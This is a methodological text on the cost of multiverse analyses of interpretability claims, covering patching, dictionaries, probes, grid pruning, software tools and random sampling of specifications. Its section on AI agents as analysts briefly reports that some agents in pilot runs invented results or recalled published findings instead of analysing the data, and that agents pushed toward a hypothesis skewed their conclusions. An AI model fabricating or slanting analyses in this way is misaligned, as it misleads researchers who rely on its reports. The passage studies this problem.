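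Pass counts can exaggerate how much time a method saves, because every method also has to load data and extract circuits. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports timings for 2,000 prompts on one NVIDIA A40 GPU, using learned features instead of connections. Gradient-based scoring took about 24 hours, and removing features one at a time took about 200, only about eight times as long. Running time also depends on the software. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, released the library that Mahale later used. On a tiny two-layer model, it ran ACDC, which removes connections one by one, much faster than the official code did.

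Memory can also be the limit. In the comparison reported in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), attribution patching was the fastest method but used more than ten times as much memory as the paper's own method, because it loaded the whole data set at once. The analyst can avoid this by adding up the final score in small batches, since it is an average over prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* processes ten prompts at a time.

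### What the fast scores lose

Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for connections in GPT-2 small, separately for each prompt, on the indirect object and year tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. With plain attribution patching, which approximates these scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The approximation generally reduced both, but it reduced the mean more.

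Reducing this kind of noise takes little compute. The standard error of an average over n prompts is the standard deviation divided by √n. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. If it equals the mean, 100 prompts give 10%, and reaching 5% takes 400. Scoring those 400 prompts takes 1,600 units, about a two-thousandth of what exact scoring takes on 100. Even with a standard deviation of three times the mean, reaching 5% would take only 3,600 prompts and 14,400 units. Finding enough prompts is harder. A template with random names can supply thousands, but Hanna and colleagues had only 190 for the task of naming the country a capital belongs to.

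Using more prompts doesn't reduce the systematic error in attribution scores. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in exact scores and overestimated effects by about a factor of two. In the outlying cases they examined, the effect of moving from the original activation to the corrupted one levelled off along the way, so the slope at the start overestimated the full effect. Méloux and colleagues found that attribution scores in GPT-2 small were generally too low. An analyst therefore can't correct the scores with a constant factor.

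Choosing a circuit depends more on the order of the scores than on their size, which is how Bayat Makou and colleagues explain why attribution patching can do well despite the poor match. However, only the top of the order affects the choice. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact scores on all six tasks, and that plain attribution patching always correlated less well. Over the full list of connections, though, plain attribution patching gave a ranking closer to the exact one, and EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 or so.

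Missing a single connection can stop a circuit from reproducing the model's behaviour. On subject-verb agreement, plain attribution patching missed the connection from the input to the first MLP, and none of its circuits with fewer than 1,000 connections reproduced the model's behaviour. On indirect objects, when Hanna and colleagues used the logit difference, circuits from both approximations levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact scores soon passed 80%. Exact scores do not always find the best circuit, because they test each connection alone. On a task about naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), one version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, and exact scoring did not.

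All of Mahale's searches used approximations from the attribution patching family, so some of the disagreement between cells in the grid may come from approximation error and not from the analysis choices. Scoring all 1,320 cells exactly, with 100 prompt pairs each, would take more than four billion passes. But an analyst could compute exact scores for a few cells and see whether the claims in those cells change.

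Another option is to run the fast method first and then apply an exact one to the connections it keeps. Syed and colleagues recommend attribution patching followed by ACDC, which together recovered the known circuit for the documentation task better than attribution patching alone. If the fast method kept 1,000 connections, patching each of them on 100 prompt pairs would take about 100,000 passes, 3% of the number needed for the full set. Syed and colleagues say that the compute ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. That seems too pessimistic, because ACDC tries each connection in turn, so the number of trials should grow roughly with the square of the number of components.

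If the fast method drops a connection, an exact second step can't recover it. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways in which attribution patching overlooks important components. They proposed a corrected version and a way to bound the probability that it still misses something. A check that relies on fast scores could report that bound alongside its flip rate.

### Where an axis sits in the tree

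Where an analysis choice enters the computation depends on the method. With exact patching, an analyst who saved the model's outputs can apply a new metric without rerunning the model, because the patched runs don't depend on the metric. Attribution patching uses the gradient of a particular metric, so a new metric requires a new backward pass.

The plain method can't use one popular metric, the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the normal ones. The KL divergence is zero in an unpatched model and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero and every connection scores zero. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients at points away from the original input. An analyst who wants to search with the KL divergence therefore has to run the extra steps.

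Varying the ablation operator takes less compute with the plain method than with EAP-IG, because the plain method's gradient does not depend on the replacement value. An analyst who stores that gradient can try many operators and corrupted inputs with one backward pass per prompt, plus forward passes to obtain the new values. EAP-IG's steps start from the corrupted input, so each new corrupted input requires repeating nearly all of them.

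Trying another threshold takes little compute after attribution patching but can take a lot after ACDC. ACDC decides whether to remove a connection by comparing its effect with the threshold, and each removal changes the model on which it tests the next connection. A new threshold can therefore change the results of later tests, so the search may need to be rerun. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* avoids this by recording the order in which ACDC removed connections and using that order to select a circuit of the required size. Methods that train a mask over the connections usually have to retrain it when the penalty on circuit size changes. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, two such methods took close to 50 minutes per run, while a method that trains a mask over components took less than six.

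Some choices arise only when the analyst tests a finished circuit. Miller and colleagues re-tested the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. They tried switching off connections instead of whole heads, using values from other prompts instead of averages, and ignoring the word positions that the circuit specifies. Two options for each of these three choices make eight tests, none of which requires a new circuit search. In the original test, the circuit produced 87% of the model's logit difference, but in the test that best matched the circuit's definition, with specific connections and positions, the median was well over 100%.

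One of the choices they examined is when to average, which an analyst can vary using stored outputs, without running the model again. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over prompts and then converted it to a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher score.

Testing can still take the most compute once scoring takes little. Hanna and colleagues found that testing was the slowest step in their larger models, because the compute it needs grows with the number of components in the circuit. They therefore cut the test to 100 examples per task. In GPT-2 small, they tried 17 circuit sizes up to 1,000 connections. With 100 prompts, that makes 1,700 test runs, slightly more than the 1,600 units for scoring with five steps.

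A different search method can also let a grid vary the corrupted input without repeating the search. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use corrupted inputs only to test the circuit. To find it, they compute gradients on several paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions that the gradients share. With 100 prompts and five paraphrases of each, the search takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes, about as many as EAP-IG with five steps.

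### Resampling without rerunning the model

To measure sampling noise, Méloux and colleagues reran the whole discovery process on each of 100 bootstrap samples. With 100 prompt pairs and five steps, the scoring alone would cost 160,000 units. Often 1,600 would do. If a connection's score is the average of its scores on individual prompts, a bootstrap sample changes only how often each prompt counts:

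resampled score = [sum over prompts of (times drawn × score on that prompt)] ÷ n.

The analyst can score every prompt once, save the results and recompute the average 100 times. For GPT-2 small, 32,491 scores on each of 100 prompts take up about 13 megabytes. Software that keeps only a running total would need a small change to save the individual scores. The analyst can also use the saved scores to compute the median instead of the mean, another choice that Méloux and colleagues varied.

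Reusing stored scores works only if a prompt's score doesn't depend on which other prompts are in the sample. With mean ablation, the score may depend on them, because the analyst often computes the average activation from the sample itself. Fixing a separate reference set in advance solves this, but the result then leaves out variation from the reference set. ACDC and trained masks need a full rerun, because what they keep in the circuit depends on the sample as a whole. The analyst can build new circuits from stored scores, but still has to run them to measure how good they are. Testing 100 resampled circuits on 100 prompts each takes 10,000 runs.

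### Dictionaries

Training a sparse dictionary takes two stages. The analyst runs the model over a large body of text to collect activations, then trains the dictionary on them. Let P be the number of parameters in the model, d the width of its activations, F the number of features and T the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The approximate numbers of arithmetic operations are

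collecting = 2 × P × T

training = 12 × d × F × T.

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. The dictionary has about 2 × d × F weights because each feature has two directions. Training it takes about six operations per weight per token.

This example uses 4 billion tokens of text and a model with 2.6 billion parameters and a width of 2,304, roughly the dimensions of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

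| Operations | 16,384 features | About a million features |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training one dictionary | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Five seeds, sharing activations | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Five seeds, each from scratch | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 6.8 × 10²⁰ |

For the smaller dictionary, an extra seed takes 8% as much compute as the first if the activations are still available. For the larger one, it takes 85% as much, and sharing activations among five seeds saves about an eighth of the total. Collecting the activations and training the dictionary take equal compute when F = P ÷ 6d, which is about 188,000 features for this model. The threshold is about 27,000 for GPT-2 small and 1.4 million for a model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, so sharing saves most in large models.

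The formula treats every feature as active on every token, but in practice only a few are. If software skips the inactive features, most of the remaining compute goes to detecting which features are active, which takes about a sixth of the formula's total. At best, training the million-feature dictionary would then take about as much compute as collecting the activations.

Training more dictionaries later without rerunning the model requires storing its activations. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer fill about 18 terabytes, and those from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B fill about 480 terabytes. An analyst who plans the seeds in advance can avoid this storage by training the dictionaries side by side and discarding each batch of activations after use. Dictionaries with different widths and sparsity levels can share the batches too. A different body of text or a new version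 of the model requires collecting activations and training dictionaries again.

Whole suites take far more compute and storage. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of more than 400 open dictionaries, Google DeepMind stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), took about 110 petabytes of storage and contains more than a trillion trained parameters. These totals cover many layers, widths and models, so they don't measure what one extra seed would require.

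Analysts can further reduce the compute needed for training by starting from the weights of a finished dictionary or by training one dictionary for several neighbouring layers. Both methods can affect the result when the aim is to check a claim. A dictionary that starts from another one may inherit its features, so agreement between them is poor evidence that training from a new random seed would produce the same features. A dictionary for several layers may merge features that separate dictionaries would keep apart.

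### Probes

Probes are so small that collecting activations takes nearly all the compute. Running the same 2.6-billion-parameter model on 10,000 sentences of 20 tokens each takes about 10¹⁵ operations. A linear probe that reads one activation per sentence has 2,304 weights, and training it for 100 rounds takes about 6 × 2,304 × 10,000 × 100, or 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. Training 500 such probes would add less than 1% to the compute used for collection. The activations for one position in each sentence, from all 26 layers, fit into 1.2 gigabytes.

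The analyst can therefore run a full grid over layers, regularisation strengths, seeds and train-test splits. New labels for the same sentences add little compute, though people may take a long time to write them. The analyst needs to collect activations again when sentences are replaced or reworded, or when the probe will read from a position that wasn't saved.

Checking whether the model *uses* the property takes much more compute. The analyst has to remove the property from the activations and run the model again, which takes up to another 10¹⁵ operations for each probe and each removal method. Testing all 500 probes this way could take 500 times as much compute as the original collection. Starting each run from the layer under study saves about half of that on average, if the analyst has stored the activations at every position in that layer. An analyst with enough compute for every probe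 in the grid may therefore have enough for only a few of these tests.

### What each change requires

The patching costs below are in forward-pass units, for 100 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small. The dictionary and probe costs are for the 2.6-billion-parameter example.

| Axis | What the analyst has to recompute | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the claim; order of averaging | Nothing, with stored outputs | Negligible |
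| Bootstrap sample | Averages of stored scores; test runs if circuit quality matters | Negligible, or 100 per circuit tested |
| Threshold, after attribution patching | The choice of circuit, and its test | About 100 per new circuit |
| Threshold, after ACDC | The search, unless the removal order is enough | Up to about 3.2 million |
| Metric or ablation operator, in testing only | Test runs, unless stored outputs are enough | 0 to 100 per circuit |
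| Metric, in the search | Backward passes for attribution patching; nothing for exact patching with stored outputs | 200 for the plain method, 1,000 with five steps |
| Corrupted input, in the search | Replacement activations for the plain method; nearly all steps for EAP-IG | 100 for the plain method, up to 1,600 with five steps |
| Prompts | The whole analysis | 400 to 6.5 million, plus tests |
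| Dictionary seed, width or sparsity | Training | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for 16,384 features |
| Dictionary text | Collection and training | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations for 16,384 features |
| Probe layer, regularisation or labels | Training | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations |
| Method of removing a probed property | Runs of the model after removal | Up to 10¹⁵ operations per probe |
| Probe sentences | Collection and training | About 10¹⁵ operations |

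## The labour of choosing, running and checking specifications

The compute for a grid grows with the number of specifications, but much of the human work grows with the number of options. Mahale planned 18,480 specifications from only 32 options on seven axes. To build that grid, Mahale had to justify each option, decide which ones could be combined and write the rule that turned circuits into claims. Mahale then had to find out why so many specifications produced nothing.

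### Building the grid

Short and colleagues suggest listing the axes and levels by reviewing the literature, consulting a panel of experts, or asking many analysts which analysis each would run. A review inherits publication bias, and a panel misses whatever its members don't know. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025) is a step-by-step tutorial for asking many analysts, with an example from a multilingual psychology project.

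Mahale took every level from a published implementation. That makes each level easy to defend, but a citation doesn't show that an option suits the model under study. Short and colleagues therefore also discuss testing each specification against a minimum quality standard. An analyst could require a circuit to reach 80% of the full model's accuracy, the threshold Bayat Makou and colleagues checked for, but would then have to defend that threshold too.

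The next task is to rule out meaningless or redundant combinations. Mahale's 32 levels form 428 pairs from different axes. Some pairs are meaningless, such as plain attribution patching with the KL divergence, which gives every connection a score of zero. Pairing every ablation operator with every corrupted input would have added 5,040 duplicate specifications to Mahale's grid.

Checking choices in pairs can miss problems that involve three or more. In Short and colleagues' example, aggressive removal of outliers becomes hard to defend when the sample is small and the statistical model is complex. They advise analysts to repeat the check for every order in which the steps could run, and to publish the reason for each exclusion. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool (SMART) for Defining Multiverse Analyses* calls the whole task "cognitively demanding and logically complex".

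The analyst also has to choose the rule that turns a result into a claim. Mahale wrote two versions, one for the person overseeing an AI system and one for a person affected by its decisions, each at three levels of detail. Both use ordinary code rather than a language model, because a model's answers could vary from run to run and nobody could separate that variation from differences between circuits. A calibration rule set the size boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" circuits in advance. Flip rates were between 0.70 and 0.77 under nine other sets of boundaries, and 0.57 when the claim left out size altogether.

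Preregistration records all these decisions before the results are in. Short and colleagues warn that without it, researchers can drop inconvenient specifications afterwards. Mahale logged every departure from the plan, with its date and whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. The log is useful because some problems appear only late. For example, Mahale found that the usual confidence intervals were invalid for very small groups of specifications, but did not devise a correction because choosing a method in response to a result was the practice under study.

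Mahale doesn't report hours of work. The decision thresholds date from 6 August 2026 and the preprint from 12 August, so the main run and final analysis took less than a week. Most of the labour probably came earlier, in designing the grid and writing the code, which has 343 automated tests.

### Tracing failures

An error that affects every specification is usually obvious, but Short and colleagues point out that an error in only some of them is harder to find and fix. One of Mahale's seven discovery objectives crashed in all 220 of its cells because a line in the software library computed a squared error against whole-number labels. Mahale confirmed that the failed cells were exactly those using that objective, which ruled out a second, unrelated fault.

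Mahale left the bug in place because the study was testing the library itself. An analyst who is mainly checking a claim about a model could reasonably repair the code and report the results with and without the repaired cells. Either way, a small pilot can catch this kind of crash early. In Mahale's design, 22 well-chosen cells out of 1,540 would cover every objective, every combination of ablation operator and corrupted input, both prompt variants and all five seeds.

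Silent failures are more dangerous. If plain attribution patching gives every connection a score of zero, software that keeps the top 100 connections may still return 100, in an arbitrary order, and the result looks like any other circuit. To catch this, the analyst has to inspect the scores, for example by flagging any cell in which they are all equal.

### Discarded specifications

A specification can also run correctly but yield no claim. In Mahale's grid, 8,279 of the 15,840 specifications (52.3%) produced no circuit that satisfied the threshold rule, and that share depended heavily on the metric.

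| Metric | Specifications kept | Discarded | Share of the planned grid | Share of the surviving set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (damage from removing the circuit) | 3,947 | 0.3% | 25% | 52% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% | 25% | 19% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% | 25% | 17% |
| Sufficiency (performance of the circuit alone) | 877 | 77.9% | 25% | 12% |

Such losses distort the results when the metric also affects the claim. Suppose a grid has 100 specifications for each of two metrics. With metric A, all 100 yield a claim, and 90 of the claims are "early layers". With metric B, only 25 yield a claim, and five of those are "early layers". Overall, 95 of the 125 claims (76%) are "early layers". Weighting the two metrics equally would give 55%. A reader who sees only the 76% can't tell that it mostly reflects metric A.

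Mahale noticed the imbalance in a trial of six cells, disclosed it before the main run and reported it without adjusting for it. Mahale also published the losses for each level, so readers can judge how far the surviving set differs from the planned one and recalculate the results under other assumptions. For example, if "no circuit" counts as a separate outcome, it is the most common, at 52%, and the flip rate falls from 0.73 to 0.67.

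The missing results could not have changed Mahale's main conclusion. In the worst case, every discarded specification, and all 2,640 that the crash removed, would have yielded the most common claim. That claim would then have 3,107 + 8,279 + 2,640 = 14,026 of the 18,480 planned specifications. The modal share would be 76%, below the 80% that Mahale required, and the flip rate would be 0.41, just over twice the limit of 0.20. The exact flip rate remains uncertain because of the missing results.

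Even a complete set of results can mislead when it mixes circuits of very different sizes. Mahale found that claims differed in 73% of pairs, while the circuits differed in whether they got a prompt right only 40% of the time, which suggested that the descriptions varied more than the circuits' behaviour. Among circuits of equal size, the gap between these rates fell below the preregistered minimum of 10 percentage points at six of the ten sizes, and was negative at five of those six. Finding this took another round of analysis, because a plot of the pooled results could not have shown it.

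Readers also have to evaluate the specifications. Rohrer and colleagues note that criticising one statistical analysis takes some effort, and that criticising hundreds may be impossible because each can have its own flaws.

### Pruning by equivalence

One way to reduce the work is to remove specifications that answer a different question, even if each would be defensible on its own. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, sort the options for each choice into three types:

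- **Equivalent (Type E):** there is good reason to expect that the options measure the same thing equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision. They belong in one grid.
- **Non-equivalent (Type N):** the options differ in one of these respects. The analyst keeps the better-justified one, or studies the others separately.
- **Uncertain (Type U):** nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or which is better. The analyst explores them in separate grids.

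They mainly argue that poor options compound across choices. If five choices have two options each and only one option per choice is justified, one specification in 32 is fully justified, or one in 243 with three options per choice. The average result is then weak evidence about the question of interest.

They illustrate this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation directly worsens depression with a true effect of 0.20. Combining 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers gives 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant, and some of those had the wrong sign. From these results, an analyst might have concluded that there was no effect.

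Del Giudice and Gangestad then reduced the grid by keeping two measures that combined several biomarkers, keeping three outlier rules and using causal reasoning to choose the control variables. They treated fatigue as uncertain because it could be either a consequence of depression or a step between inflammation and depression. This left two grids of six specifications each, one without fatigue as a control and one with it. Leaving fatigue out was correct for these data, and all six estimates without it were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16. With fatigue included, the estimates lay between −0.04 and 0.01.

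The example shows that a large grid can hide a real effect, and pruning it cut the number of runs by 99%. But the two researchers had created the data themselves and could assume most of the correct causal structure. Even so, they got two incompatible answers and would have needed other evidence to choose between them.

In a patching study, this kind of pruning would keep the random seeds together but separate the ablation operators. If Mahale had built a separate grid for each combination of ablation operator and corrupted input, each grid would have had 840 specifications instead of 18,480. This would have made the question clearer, but most of the disagreement would have remained, because the flip rate was still 0.70 among pairs of specifications with the same ablation operator.

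The main objection is that the sorting is itself an arbitrary choice. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain cases to be common and warn that, without preregistration, researchers may call options equivalent when that supports their result. Even honest researchers may build different multiverses, as happened in research on teenagers' well-being and digital technology. Orben and Przybylski built a specification curve from three data sets and found only a small association. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of the choices, built their own curve from the same data and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

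Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers must publish a detailed justification for every decision. That lets others criticise the sorting, but two teams may still sort the options differently. A stronger safeguard is to sort before running the grid and judge equivalence by something other than the claim itself. When Del Giudice and Gangestad suspected that one biomarker was poor, they checked its correlation with the other biomarkers, not with depression. An analyst who called two ablation operators equivalent only if they located a behaviour in the same layers would be certain to find agreement between them.

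Whether pruning is needed also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Short and colleagues consider it unnecessary when the aim is to learn why published studies disagree, because the options that researchers actually use are then the object of study, whether or not they are equivalent. An analyst who can run the full grid can report results for both the full and pruned grids, since the pruned grid is part of the full one. This saves no runs, but it shows how much pruning changes the results.

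### Software for multiverse analysis

Several free tools handle the bookkeeping. With mucollective's *multiverse*, a package for the statistical language R, the analyst writes the options as branches in a single script and sets conditions on which ones can be combined. Another R package, *multitool*, is for building an analysis in small steps and keeping track of the results, according to its RDocumentation page. The *Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool* (SMART), from the German research programme META-REP, covers the planning stage. Most of the other tools below come from a list by Short and colleagues.

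| Tool | What it does | Language or format |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | Guides the analyst through listing, combining and justifying options, with an optional check for equivalence | Web app |
| Boba | Splits an analysis into modules, runs the combinations and plots the results | Any programming language |
| multiverse | Runs all permitted branches of one script | R |
| mverse | Gives students a simpler interface to multiverse | R |
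| multitool | Builds, runs and plots a grid step by step | R |
| specr | Runs the specifications and draws a specification curve | R |
| Milliways | Plots results and lets readers select subsets | JavaScript |
| Multiverse Sampling Tool | Selects specifications when the full grid is too large | Python |
| multifear | Runs and plots grids for research on fear conditioning | R |
| Comet | Runs and plots grids for brain imaging | Python |

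None of these tools is specific to neural networks. Boba is probably the easiest to adapt to a patching study, because it works with any language. The R tools require a statistical estimate from each specification, so an analyst would first have to export the circuits or claims from the interpretability software. No tool can determine whether an option is scientifically sound. SMART, for instance, only records the analyst's reasons.

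### Naming features and interpreting circuits

The hardest step to automate is interpretation, such as working out what each group of heads in a circuit does. Mahale's grid contains 3,218 distinct circuits, and interpreting them at one hour each would take a person about 80 working weeks. Mahale's rule avoids this work by reporting only simple properties, such as which layers dominate. The grid therefore checks where the behaviour seems to be located, but not the more interesting claim that the "name movers" copy the remaining name.

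An analyst could turn part of that claim into code by writing a program that counts a head as a name mover if it attends to the remaining name and raises that name's score. The analyst could then check every circuit, but the cut-offs for "attends" and "raises" would become new axes. The program would also find only roles that someone had already thought of.

Sparse dictionaries pose the same problem on a larger scale. At two minutes per feature, a person would need about 14 working weeks to name all 16,384 features of one dictionary. Training the dictionary again with a new seed would mean repeating much of that work. Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries of about 32,000 features, and the overlap they found would leave about 19,000 new features to name in the second.

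A language model can write the descriptions instead, but this takes compute. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters processes 5,000 tokens per feature to write and test each description. For 16,384 features, that is 82 million tokens and about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, six times as many as training the dictionary in the earlier example. Someone still has to check whether the descriptions are right. At two minutes each, checking a random sample of 100 takes a little over three hours, but it measures only the overall error rate. If the claim concerns one particular feature, the analyst should examine that feature under every seed and can leave most of the others unnamed.

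### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can take over more of the work by writing and running whole analyses. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested this on three statistical questions, none about interpretability. One was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In an earlier project, 29 human teams had analysed the same data, and 20 found significant evidence of bias. Projects with many human teams can take months or years to organise.

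Bertran and colleagues used four language models from 2025 as agents. Each agent received a data set, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but chose the variables, statistical model and treatment of missing data itself. It had at most an hour. The researchers also tested five versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The other two told the agent to look for results that supported the hypothesis, and the stronger one encouraged it to do so by any means.

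A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run, including the code and its output. It approved 3,303 of 4,946 runs, about two-thirds. In pilot runs, some agents had invented results and others had recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor rejected 21 to 23% of runs with the first three prompts but more than half of those with the last two.

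The approved analyses still disagreed widely. Estimates of the link between watching television news and how closely people's policy views match their ideology ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the data set, with the prompt that pushed hardest for support than with the most sceptical prompt. Auditing narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them. Describing the hypothesis as true or false made much less difference than telling the agent to search for support.

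The auditor needs checking too, because it did not reliably detect when an agent had confused the direction of an effect. Agents made this mistake in fewer than 1% of analyses, and the researchers corrected those cases with a fixed rule. The auditor was also the same model as one of the four analysts, and that analyst had the lowest rejection rate (18%, compared with 26 to 48% for the others). The low rate might reflect better work or the auditor's leniency towards its own style, although the auditor rejected 41% and 48% of that analyst's runs under the two prompts that asked for support. Human spot checks can limit the risk. If a person finds no serious errors in 60 randomly chosen approved runs, the true rate of serious errors among approved runs is probably below 5%.

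Letting agents choose specifications also differs from running a grid, because the model and the prompt, rather than the analyst, determine how often each option appears. The modal share may therefore mainly reflect the agents' tendencies. Agents may be more useful for carrying out specifications that people have already chosen. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee project, with permission to depart from it, the estimates clustered around the team's original result. This was a single case, but the same approach could show which choices a published circuit study left unstated.

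AI agents reduce the labour of coding an analysis but add another analysis choice, the prompt. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish their exact prompts with their code and data.

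## Testing a random sample of specifications

An analyst who can't run a full grid can list every specification, pick some at random, and run only those. The fraction of the sample that supports the claim then estimates the fraction in the whole grid. The analyst doesn't have to guess which choices matter, and can calculate in advance how far off the estimate is likely to be.

### Why the size of the grid hardly matters

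Suppose a claim holds in a fraction p of a grid of N specifications, and the analyst runs n of them, picked at random without repeats. In about 95% of such samples, the observed fraction differs from p by no more than

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n] × √[(N − n) ÷ (N − 1)].

The grid's size affects only the last factor, which stays close to one unless the sample covers a large part of the grid. The margins below are in percentage points and assume a modal share of 0.41, as in Mahale's grid.

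| Specifications run | Grid of 8,000 | Grid of 8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 1,600 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

A random sample of 400 specifications is 5% of the smaller grid and 0.005% of the larger one, but it estimates the share that yield the claim almost equally precisely for both. That share is 41% in each grid, so each random pick has a 41% chance of yielding the claim regardless of the grid's size. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs.

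The specifications in a grid share data and many settings, so their results are related, and Short and colleagues warn against analysing them as if they were independent samples. The margin above relies on the random number generator that picks the specifications, not on their independence, and it applies only to the share of this grid that yields the claim.

The margin of error for the flip rate takes more care to calculate, because 400 claims form 79,800 pairs and each claim belongs to 399 of them. For Mahale's flip rate of 0.73, the correct margin is about 2.9 percentage points, but treating the pairs as independent would give about 0.3. Mahale avoided this mistake by resampling specifications rather than pairs when calculating confidence intervals. Even with the wider margin, 400 claims would have been more than enough to show that the flip rate was far above Mahale's limit of 0.20.

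Because 52.3% of Mahale's specifications yielded no claim, getting 400 claims would have taken about 840 picks. Rohrer and colleagues point out that the usual standard error of a proportion understates uncertainty because it ignores problems such as non-response and misclassification. Specifications that yield no circuit are a kind of non-response. They cause an imbalance between metrics that a larger sample doesn't correct.

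Random sampling has been part of the specification curve since its first version. When a grid is too large to run in full, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest a random subset of "say, a few thousand specifications". With 2,000, the margin of error is at most 2.2 percentage points. Running that many is manageable for regressions, which usually take a fraction of a second each, but it can take a lot of compute for patching. One specification of Mahale's grid would take 2,600 forward-pass units if run separately, so 2,000 would take 5.2 million, slightly more than the 4.8 million for the whole grid with shared work.

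In their hurricane example, Simonsohn and colleagues ran all 1,728 specifications and sampled only for the graph, which shows the 50 highest estimates, the 50 lowest and 200 random ones from the rest. The extremes are easy to inspect, but a reader can't judge from the graph how common they are, because they make up a third of the estimates shown and only 6% of the full set.

Sampling could save more computation in their significance test. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes many times and rerun every specification on each shuffled data set to see what the curve would look like if names had no effect. A thousand shuffles would take 1.7 million regressions. An analyst who picked 200 specifications at random beforehand and reused them for every shuffle would need 200,000.

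### Refuting a claim takes fewer runs than certifying it

One counterexample refutes the assertion that a claim holds under every defensible analysis. In a grid where the claim holds in 41% of the specifications that yield any claim, a random sample of four of those specifications will include a counterexample 97% of the time (1 − 0.41⁴). Someone still has to check that the contradicting specification ran correctly and is defensible, but that is much less work than checking the whole grid.

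Support for a claim builds up more slowly. Suppose the analyst wants to show that at least a fraction q of specifications agree with it. If the true fraction were below q, the probability that n random picks would all agree would be less than qⁿ. The analyst therefore chooses n so that this probability is at most 5%:

qⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(q).

For q = 0.80, this gives 13.4, which rounds up to 14 picks. Mahale considered requiring 80%, 90% or 95% agreement before filing a claim with a regulator, and the first column below shows how many picks each standard would take if no disagreements turned up. An analyst who expects a few exceptions can plan a larger sample that allows one or two disagreements.

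| Agreement to be shown | No disagreement | At most one | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The confidence level describes the procedure, which will pass a claim less than 5% of the time if agreement is below the standard. The probability that a claim that has passed meets the standard isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

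The analyst has to choose the column before starting. Someone who plans 14 picks, finds one disagreement and then adds eight more picks to try to pass under the second column has two chances to pass. A claim with agreement just under 80% would then pass about 7% of the time.

Even quite robust claims often fail these tests. If 95% of specifications agree, a sample of 14 will all agree only 49% of the time. If 99% agree, a sample of 59 still has a 45% chance of containing a disagreement. A failed test therefore doesn't show that agreement is below the standard. To show with the same confidence that agreement is below 80%, the analyst would need at least six disagreements in 14. In Mahale's grid, about 93% of samples of 14 would contain that many, even for the most common claim.

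These numbers hold only if the analyst states the claim before sampling. Otherwise, the analyst can choose a claim that fits the sample. For example, if nine of 14 results locate a behaviour in the early layers and five locate it in the late layers, all 14 are consistent with the claim that it is "not mainly in the middle layers", which passes the test because the analyst built it from the results.

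Trying several wordings causes a milder form of the same problem. If each of ten unrelated statements holds in just under 80% of specifications, the chance that at least one passes the 14-pick test is about 36%. An analyst who lists the ten statements in advance can allow for this by dividing the 5% among them. Each statement must then hold in all 24 picks instead of 14, and the analyst can use the same 24 picks for all ten.

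Choosing the most common claim in a sample also inflates the modal share. If a grid has ten equally common claims, the true modal share is 10%. In a sample of five, however, the most common claim always has a share of at least 20%, and about 70% of the time its share is 40% or more. Larger samples reduce this inflation, but the most common claim in the sample may still differ from the most common one in the grid. In a random sample of 25 claims from Mahale's grid, the leading late-layer claim would outnumber the leading early-layer claim about a fifth of the time, even though the early-layer claim is more common in the full grid.

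A published analysis is a natural source for the claim because it exists before the sampling starts. The analyst should leave the published specification out of the 14 sampled, since the claim came from its result. Including it would leave only 13 specifications that test the claim and raise the error rate to 5.5%.

### What a random sample misses

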